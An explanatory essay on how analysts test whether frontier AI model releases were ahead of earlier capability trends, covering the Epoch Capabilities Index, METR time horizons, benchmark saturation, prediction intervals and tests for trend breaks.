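# Were recent frontier AI releases predictable from earlier trends? How claims of surprise are tested

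## What it means to call a model release expected

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new artificial intelligence models several times a year. The best models have improved steadily enough that researchers draw trend lines through their test scores. After almost every major release, people argue about whether the new model roughly fits the trend or is a sign that something has changed. They argue mostly about frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available when they appear. To settle the argument, one has to compare the release with a baseline, which can be a trend fitted to earlier models, a curve of falling costs, or a forecast recorded beforehand.

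Careful analysts can reach very different estimates of how far ahead of trend the same model is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing a large increase in capabilities, gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May, pooled public test results on computer security and estimated that the model was only three-quarters of a month ahead of trend. In June, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated about seven months. Both analyses measured hacking ability by fitting lines to the scores of earlier models. But Epoch AI used harder tests that had come out in the meantime, and it separated the version that partners received from an earlier, weaker one.

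Estimates of general ability also varied. The blog post put the model one or two months ahead, while the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, interpreted Anthropic's own scores as about six months of progress in two. Much of this disagreement arises because the analysts made different comparisons, and explaining those comparisons requires some terminology.

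### How developers build and test models

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a developer runs the model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the numbers so that it predicts each next fragment of text a little better. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by doing more pretraining. Then they began to put serious effort into a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Reasoning models are models that have learned in this way to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

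Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Any one benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, so Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Scaling laws are the main reason to expect progress on such scores to be predictable. Other things equal, more training gives smoothly better results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrated this with round numbers in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

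That rule does not include time, so it produces a trend over time only if spending grows at a steady pace. If budgets go up tenfold every two years, then on Amodei's numbers scores go up ten points a year, plus whatever better methods and chips add. One unusually large training run can therefore produce a model that scores well above the trend over time but exactly where the scaling law predicts. Todd thinks something like this may explain Mythos Preview, which costs about five times more to use and so may be about five times larger. Anyone who knew the size of the run in advance had a reason to expect a high score, but most outsiders did not know it.

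### Straight lines and months ahead

Some measures of AI ability grow exponentially. The evaluation organisation METR publishes one of them, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, often 50%. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 hours. On an ordinary chart this curve keeps getting steeper, so the newest model always looks like a break with the past. The step from 8 to 16 hours adds more than all the earlier steps combined, even though the doubling time is still four months.

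A logarithmic scale removes the illusion, because on it every doubling takes up the same height. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), so that log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

The right-hand equation describes a line with slope 1/d, which stays straight under steady exponential growth and bends when the doubling time changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes logarithms of METR's time horizons for this reason, but leaves the ECI untransformed because it already rises roughly in a straight line.

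A model's gap from a straight-line trend is its measured value minus the value the trend gives for its release date. Points on an index mean little to most people, so analysts usually divide the gap by the trend's monthly slope to get the number of months the model is ahead of trend, or behind it if the gap is negative.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the date of its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Epoch AI had fitted a line to the leading reasoning models, using data as of 1 September. The line rises by 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month, and reaches 167.9 on 9 November. If the model scored 170.2, a hypothetical figure used here only to show the arithmetic, it would be 2.3 points above the line, or about two months ahead of trend (2.3 / 1.17). That would not be remarkable, because Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, the range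 in which a single new leading model should fall nine times in ten if the trend holds, extends up to about 173.9 on that date. A model would have to be about five months ahead of trend to exceed that range.

On a logarithmic scale the conversion is even simpler, because the gap in time is the number of doublings between the model and the trend, multiplied by the doubling time. A model with a 16-hour horizon when the trend gives 8 hours is one doubling ahead, which is four months if horizons double every four months.

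Phrases like Todd's "6 months of progress in only 2" are easy to misread because they compare a model with its predecessor, not with the trend. If the predecessor was on trend, a model that makes six months of progress in two is four months ahead of trend, not six. If the predecessor was behind trend, the new model may only have caught up.

### Three meanings of surprise

People who call a release surprising may mean one of three things. Statistical surprise means that the release lies far from a fitted trend. Forecast surprise means that forecasts recorded earlier gave it a low probability. Public surprise means that people or markets reacted strongly. One kind of surprise is sometimes evidence for another, but each can occur without the others.

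In a hypothetical example, the leading score on an index has risen by one point a month for years, and new leaders nearly always score within two points of the trend line. Extending that line gives 160 for June.

Suppose a company releases a model in June that scores 166, six months earlier than the trend predicted. A year before, the company had announced that it was preparing a training run ten times the usual size, and forecasters who took this into account had predicted a score of about 165. The company sells the model to a few drug makers, and no newspaper mentions it. The release is a large surprise statistically, but not in any other sense.

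Now suppose the model scores 160, exactly on the trend line, but in January most forecasters had expected progress to stall and had given only a 5% chance to any score above 157. The press again ignores the result. The forecasters have to explain why they thought such a score was unlikely, but the people who extended the trend line do not.

Finally, in a hypothetical case, the model scores 160, as forecasters expected, and the company makes it available for free on every phone. Millions of people who last tried a chatbot two years ago see twenty-four points of progress in one afternoon, and a competitor's shares fall by a tenth. The release astonishes the public, although the model was ordinary by every other measure.

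At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked for predictions about AI at the end of that year, and 421 people answered. The best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 2% when the survey opened, rose to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model, and finished the year at 40.7%. The rise was large, but the median forecast, as Epoch AI reported, was 40%. The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Because the same group can forecast mathematics scores well and revenue badly, calling "AI progress" expected or surprising is only meaningful if the kind of progress is specified.

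### Surprising to whom, and as of when

A claim of surprise is incomplete without a measure, a baseline, an information date, and a person or group who was supposedly surprised. The measure is the ability, price or other quantity being tracked. Analysts arrived at two readings of Mythos Preview's hacking skill because they used different tests for nominally the same ability. The information date is the cutoff for information that may be used to work out what was expected.

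How far ahead of trend OpenAI's o1 was at its release in December 2024 depends on both the baseline and the information date. Epoch AI now fits two lines to the ECI. One runs through the leading models of the older kind and rises a little over 6 points a year, and the other runs through the leading reasoning models and rises 14 points a year. o1 scored 142.7. The older line gives 134.3 for its release date, which puts o1 almost sixteen months ahead of trend. The reasoning line gives 141.0, which puts it less than a month and a half ahead.

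Both calculations are correct. But nobody could have drawn the reasoning line in December 2024, because it is fitted to o1 and eleven later models. An observer at the time could have drawn something close to the older line. Judged by the public scores available then, o1 was a big statistical surprise. It looks ordinary now only because the models after it kept up the pace.

Whether a release was expected depends on the person, because people learn about a model at different times. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, the company was using an early version internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic's staff could hardly have been surprised by the April announcement. They may have been surprised in February, or when the first training results came in, but an outsider cannot tell unless the company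 kept and published a dated forecast. Partners with early access fall somewhere between the staff and the public.

People can know different things even when all the information is public. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable models V3 and R1, in December 2024 and January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Amodei wrote that V3 was "on trend" for falling costs and that Anthropic had noticed it a month before the crash. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he attributed the mistaken reactions to people who had not been following the technology closely and had missed many of the earlier steps. His account of who was surprised is plausible, but he gave it after the event and heads a competing company, so it cannot show on its own that insiders had expected a model like V3 at that price and date.

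### What rests on the answer

Safety planning already uses trends. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's ability to automate AI research as well below that of its own engineers and "on the expected trendline of improvement". If such trends hold, a developer or a government can estimate roughly when a dangerous ability will arrive and prepare for it. But safeguards timed to a trend will come too late if a model is released half a year ahead of it.

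Amodei's argument about DeepSeek bore on American limits on selling advanced chips to China. He argued that the most powerful future systems would still need millions of chips, and that DeepSeek's low costs did not change this because his estimate already assumed costs would fall at about that rate. A real break in the cost trend would have cast doubt on that estimate and on part of the case for the limits. Many Nvidia investors, facing much the same question about future demand for chips, sold their shares, and Amodei called the resulting fall in the share price baffling.

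Whether a release was expected matters most for judging how fast AI as a whole is advancing. In spring 2026, Todd thought that if existing trends continued, something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, would probably arrive within three to four years. He thought an acceleration could bring it in one or two.

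## Measuring capability on a scale that can be extrapolated

An analyst calculates how many months ahead of trend a model is by dividing the gap between its score and the trend by the trend's slope. This only makes sense on a scale where progress has been fairly steady. Progress in benchmark percentages, the most common way to report it, usually isn't steady enough. Progress on the ECI and METR's time horizon has been steadier, but both measures become unreliable for the newest and strongest models, which are the ones people argue about.

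### Why benchmark percentages make poor trend lines

A score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and the usable range is often narrower. Random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Within this range, scores tend to follow an S-curve. They barely change while the tasks are too hard, rise quickly once models can solve some of them, and level off when few unsolved tasks remain.

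If each of five successive models improves on the last by the same amount of underlying ability, their scores on a typical S-curve might be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. An analyst who extended the line through the first two scores would expect 22% from the third model and mistake its 50% for a breakthrough. Someone who extended the line through the middle three would expect an impossible 126% from the fifth, and might wrongly conclude that progress had stalled.

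### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a version of this argument in 2022 and 2023, when some abilities seemed to appear without warning as language models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it.

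Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and only a perfect answer earns credit, its score is roughly p^10. As p rises from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11%, 35% and 90%. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was smooth rather than sudden. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, had appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

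Wei answered that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a person who needs a sum has little use for an answer with nine of its ten digits correct. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues added evidence that scoring rules do not fully explain sudden improvements. They plotted test results against pretraining loss and found that on some tasks, models performed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even under smooth scoring.

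The mirage argument also has a practical limit. Finding a smooth curve after the results are known is much easier than forecasting a score, because a forecaster has to know in advance which underlying quantity rises steadily and how it translates into the score people care about.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI tries to estimate such a quantity from many benchmarks at once. The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model m a single number for its ability, C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The expected score is then

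score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point, and it is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard.

With this formula, the same difference in ability can produce a large or small difference in benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On WinoGrande, an older test of common sense with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula gives 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, it gives 17% and 93%. If that benchmark's difficulty were 4, both models would score below 1%.

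Two models that have no benchmarks in common can be compared through models that have taken the benchmarks of both. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and scored 50%, and a new model has taken only a hard test and scored 88%. If a third model scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, and both slopes equal 1, then the hard test is two units more difficult than the easy one. On a scale where the easy test's difficulty is 0, the old model's ability is 0, the third's is 2 and the new one's is 4. Ho and colleagues compare all their models and benchmarks at once. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, and searched by computer for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

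The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The public index uses a different zero and unit, so its scores are in the 140s or 160s instead of between 1 and 3. The choice doesn't affect how many months ahead of trend a model is, because the model's gap from the trend and the trend's monthly rise change by the same factor.

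An ability of 2.65 means little by itself, so the paper compares it with a familiar difference and also converts abilities into METR's time horizons. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, and o1-mini is about halfway between them. The formula for the time horizon in minutes is exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the ability. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The fit is fairly close, since ability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

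Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the roughly straight trend over time comes from the data, which is a good reason to extrapolate on this scale.

The error bars on individual models are harder to interpret. Each bar shows how far Ho and colleagues could shift a model's ability before the overall fit became 5% worse. This is a sensitivity check, with no stated probability that the true value lies inside the bar. Small errors matter because 0.05 units is about a month of progress, and the ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months. New, very hard benchmarks add to the uncertainty. Nearly every model scores close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

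Reducing ability to one number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company whose strengths match the mix of benchmarks will therefore look further ahead of trend. A high score also does not necessarily mean that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

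Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. Lewis argues that calling a model a big leap requires a scale on which an extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as an extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI ability has this property. That seems right, and the logistic formula does not solve the problem, because its units depend on an assumption about the shape of the curve. But a scale can be useful for prediction without equal units. If leading scores have reliably risen by 14 points a year, a model 7 points above the line came about six months early, however much those 7 points matter to a user. The objection is a bigger problem for claims that progress is accelerating, because stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a straight line into a curve.

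### How METR's time horizon works

METR ties its scale to something outside AI, the time people need for the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt timed tasks, and it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no reliable times and relies mostly on expert estimates, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

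A model then attempts each task several times, with every attempt scored as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the probability equal to p and solving for t gives the p-horizon:

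p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, values close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, because the bracket equals 1 at p = 50%. At p = 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, and (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, so the horizon is about 1 hour and 11 minutes. With a steeper curve of β = 1, it would be 3 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how long a task we can give them with reasonable confidence of success.

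A 12-hour horizon describes how long the tasks would take a person, not, as people often assume, how long the model works on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person is also more like a new hire than someone who already knows the project. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean a 50% chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

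The original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth but question whether each doubling represents an equal gain in capability. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that crosses the 2-to-30-minute range can show an unusually large jump on METR's chart without having improved unusually much.

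### What happened when METR revised the test

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definitions or human times of 53 others. It then re-estimated 14 models, including these (in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals for the new estimates):

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
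| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose, so the trend since 2023 got steeper and its doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's estimate rose by about 0.63 doublings, equal to almost three months of progress at the new rate, although the trend line it would be judged against also moved. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

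Few of the tasks are long. Critics of the original version pointed out that it contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the leading models crossed in 2025, so a couple of extra successes could noticeably change an estimate. The revision raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them.

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its results depend on analysis choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that made the curves too shallow, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR lists several other reasonable choices that would lower them further. Most of these have little effect on the estimates for older models but a large effect on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on the chart at the time.

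Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, which made its fitted curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record.

When METR left out the tasks it had published, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The difference, equal to about three months of progress, came almost entirely from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem.

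The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many whose lengths are overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's estimate by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

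Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate much less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect whether a release was on trend, because it shifts the release and the trend line together. Errors that mainly affect the newest model do distort the comparison, and several of the problems in METR's note are of that kind.

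### What saturation does to a verdict

When Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, METR's task suite was nearly saturated, with too few unsolved tasks left to tell the best models apart. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model's estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and so very few that a much stronger model would fail.

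The interval is also very wide when converted to months of progress. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about five hours. If it was exactly on trend and horizons double every 131 days, the trend gives about seven and a half hours for Opus 4.6. A horizon of 12 hours would put Opus 4.6 about three months ahead of trend, while the ends of the interval, 5.3 and 66 hours, would put it two months behind and more than thirteen months ahead. The test could not distinguish a slightly disappointing model from the largest leap on record. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally but still concluded that her January forecasts had been much too conservative.

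In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best-known chart of AI progress was therefore little help in judging whether a release had broken the trend, just when people most wanted to know.

METR released its replacement on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research. The update keeps the time horizon but adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some of the new tasks require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*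 (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that on tasks with checkable answers, recent models including GPT-6 Astra reached horizons of about a human work week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The longer tasks are hard enough that the strongest models fail some of them again. But timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, so such a test has to rely more on estimated lengths, and open-ended work needs human graders. It is also unclear how far a trend on tidy tasks applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios do not show that either measure is wrong, because such different kinds of task should give different numbers.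 The more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that finding is right, a release can be on trend for benchmark tasks and well behind it for everyday research work.

### Benchmarks built from what models cannot do

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers build a harder one from tasks that current models fail. Scores on the new benchmark therefore start near zero, and any later success looks explosive. The ARC-AGI series, begun by the AI researcher François Chollet, is an extreme case, because its designers look for problems that are easy for people and hard for AI.

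ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, puts models into small interactive environments without instructions. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

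It is hard to see what trend could have predicted these results. The first few percentage scores were too close to zero to give a meaningful slope. Time horizons would have been misleading, because the test was designed to find tasks for which human completion time is a poor guide to difficulty. By METR's estimates, o3 could handle software tasks that take people one and a half to two hours, yet it failed nearly all of these puzzles, which people typically solve in minutes.

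A trend in general ability looks more promising. The formula from Ho and colleagues can reproduce the rise on ARC-AGI-2 without any acceleration. At 0.55 units a year, leading models gain about 0.83 units in eighteen months, which is enough to lift the score from 3% to about 96% if the benchmark has a slope of 8. But nobody could have known the slope in May 2025. Starting from o3's score of 3%, the formula predicts that leading models would reach 50% in under ten months if the slope is 8, but would take more than three years if it is 2.

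For ARC-AGI-3, the same calculation requires a slope of about 15 or more. Either its tasks are unusually similar in difficulty, or models improved faster on this kind of problem than in general, perhaps because developers worked on it once the benchmark was public.

The history of other benchmarks allowed a cruder forecast. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, so there was good reason to expect high scores on ARC-AGI-2 eventually, but not to predict the month. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can predict future models' scores on tests that haven't been built yet, so even this kind of forecast has to wait until a benchmark exists. A forecast for ARC-AGI-3 would also have had to specify the setup, which changed the same model's score by almost 30 points.

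## Fitting a trend and testing a release against it

Model scores scatter around even the steadiest trend, so nearly every release is a little above or below it. A gap from the trend is evidence of something unusual only if it is large compared with that scatter. Statisticians make this comparison with a prediction interval, which they can calculate from release dates and scores alone.

### The prediction interval

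The analyst first sets an information date and ignores every model released after it. The next step is to fit a straight line to the remaining scores by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps, and to extend that line to the new model's release date. If the trend holds, the new score should fall in this range 95% of the time:

ŷ ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

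Here ŷ is the value the line gives for the new model's date, and n is the number of earlier models. The residual spread, s, measures how far those models typically lie from the line. The analyst calculates it by squaring each model's gap from the line, adding up the squares, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root. The divisor is n − 2 because the line's level and slope were both chosen to fit these same points, which makes the gaps smaller overall than they would be around the true trend.

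The multiplier k comes from Student's t distribution. It is close to 1.96 with many earlier models, but 2.45 with eight and 4.30 with four, because a spread estimated from only a few points may be badly wrong.

Under the square root, the 1 represents the new model's own scatter around the line, 1/n the uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term the uncertainty about its slope. This last term grows as the new model's date t₀ moves away from t̄, the average date of the earlier models, and is smaller when their dates tᵢ are more spread out.

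Charts of AI progress often shade a confidence band around the trend instead. Its formula is the same but without the 1, so the band shows only where the trend line might be. Penn State's statistics course page *Prediction Interval for a New Response* points out that enough data can shrink the confidence band almost to nothing, but not the prediction interval. Even if we knew the trend exactly, we could not predict how far from it the next model would fall.

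### An example with eight models

Suppose eight leading models came out in months 0, 4, 7, 10, 14, 17, 20 and 24, and the line fitted to their scores starts at 130 and rises by one point a month. A ninth model comes out in month 26 and scores 161.8. The line gives 156 for that month, so the model is 5.8 points above the trend, which at one point a month puts it 5.8 months ahead.

The average date of the first eight models is month 12, and their squared distances from it add up to 474. The new model is 14 months from that average, which gives a squared distance of 196. The square root is therefore √(1 + 1/8 + 196/474), or 1.24, and the interval extends 2.447 × 1.24 × s, or about 3.04 times the residual spread, on either side of the line.

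With a spread of 1.5 points, the interval runs from 151.4 to 160.6 and excludes the new model, but with a spread of 2 points, it runs from 149.9 to 162.1 and includes it. Eight models are too few to determine which spread is right, since an estimate of 1.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 1 and 3.3. The two results are also closer than they look, because a model that was on trend would land this far from the line about 2% of the time with the smaller spread and about 6% of the time with the larger one.

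With a spread of 2, the confidence band extends only 3.6 points from the line. If a chart shaded that band, the new model would fall well outside it and look like a breakthrough, even though it is within the prediction interval.

The formula also relies on assumptions that AI releases don't fully meet. Penn State's list includes a straight trend, independent errors that follow a normal distribution, and a new observation within the range of the earlier data. A new release always comes after the earlier ones, so it never meets the last condition. The slope term widens the interval for later dates but doesn't account for a bend in the trend. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned that such intervals tend to be too narrow in practice. Forecasters estimate the scatter from the data they used to fit the model, and real forecast errors are usually larger because they chose the wrong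 model or circumstances changed.

ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI also accounts for their uncertainty when predicting the next leader's score. It refitted the trend line to 500 resampled versions of the index and pooled the predictions. The resulting 90% interval extends further above the trend than below it. For 3 December 2026, the trend value is 168.8 and the interval runs from 165.2 to 175.0, so a model six points above trend would fall inside the interval, but one four points below would not. The interval also widens with time, from 8 points in June 2026, when the last model in the fit came out, to just over 10 by January 2027.

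### Noise, a jump or a trend break

Todd asked whether Claude Mythos Preview broke from the faster trend that began in 2024. This is hard to answer from that model alone, because one unusual score does not show what caused it. Later releases are more informative, because each possible explanation of that score predicts different scores for them.

If the ninth model in the example was ahead only through noise, such as a lucky match between its strengths and the benchmarks, later models should return to the old line. After a jump, they should stay 5.8 points above it. After a trend break, the gap should keep growing. If progress doubles to two points a month from the ninth model onwards, the predictions are:

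| Explanation | Month 30 | Month 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 160.0 | 164.0 |
| Jump | 165.8 | 169.8 |
| Trend break | 169.8 | 177.8 |

A likelihood ratio measures how much better one explanation predicts an observed score than another does. If scores scatter normally with spread s around each prediction, the ratio in favour of explanation B over explanation A is

exp((d_A² − d_B²) / 2s²),

where d_A and d_B are the distances between the observed score and the two predictions.

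Suppose the next model is released in month 30 and scores 167, and the spread is 2. The score is 7 points from the noise prediction and 1.2 from the jump prediction, so the ratio for a jump over noise is about 380 to 1. But it is also only 2.8 points from the trend-break prediction, so the ratio for a jump over a trend break is 2.2 to 1. If another model scores 171 in month 34, the ratio for a jump over a trend break is 270 to 1 from that score alone and about 600 to 1 from the two scores together.

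These ratios are somewhat too extreme because they are calculated as if the jump were exactly 5.8 points, when part of the ninth model's lead may have been luck. They also need to be combined with how plausible each explanation was to begin with. Still, noise can typically be ruled out before a jump can be told from a trend break. One more release can be enough to rule out noise, but telling a jump from a trend break takes longer because the two predictions start at the same point and separate only gradually.

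The first reasoning models provide a real case. Extending Epoch AI's line for the older kind of model gives these gaps for later leaders on the ECI:

| Model | Release | Points above the older line |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 8.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 14.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 18.8 |

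If the gap between new releases and the earlier trend never closes, it is not just noise. If it also keeps growing, a jump alone cannot explain it, and the rate of progress must have changed. By this test, reasoning models brought such a trend break, and probably a jump as well.

### Dating the 2024 acceleration

Before separating the two kinds of model, Epoch AI had looked for a change of pace in the ECI as a whole. It fitted a line with a single bend to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The leading score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, an acceleration of almost 90%. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024.

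A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for each extra adjustable number. The bent line scored 43.6 and the straight line 48.8, where lower is better. That gives an evidence ratio of exp((48.8 − 43.6) / 2), or about 13.5 to 1, in favour of the bent line. The stricter Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gave about 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the bent line scored better in 90% of them on the AIC and about 80% on the BIC.

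The evidence for some acceleration is therefore fairly good, but the size and date of that acceleration are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

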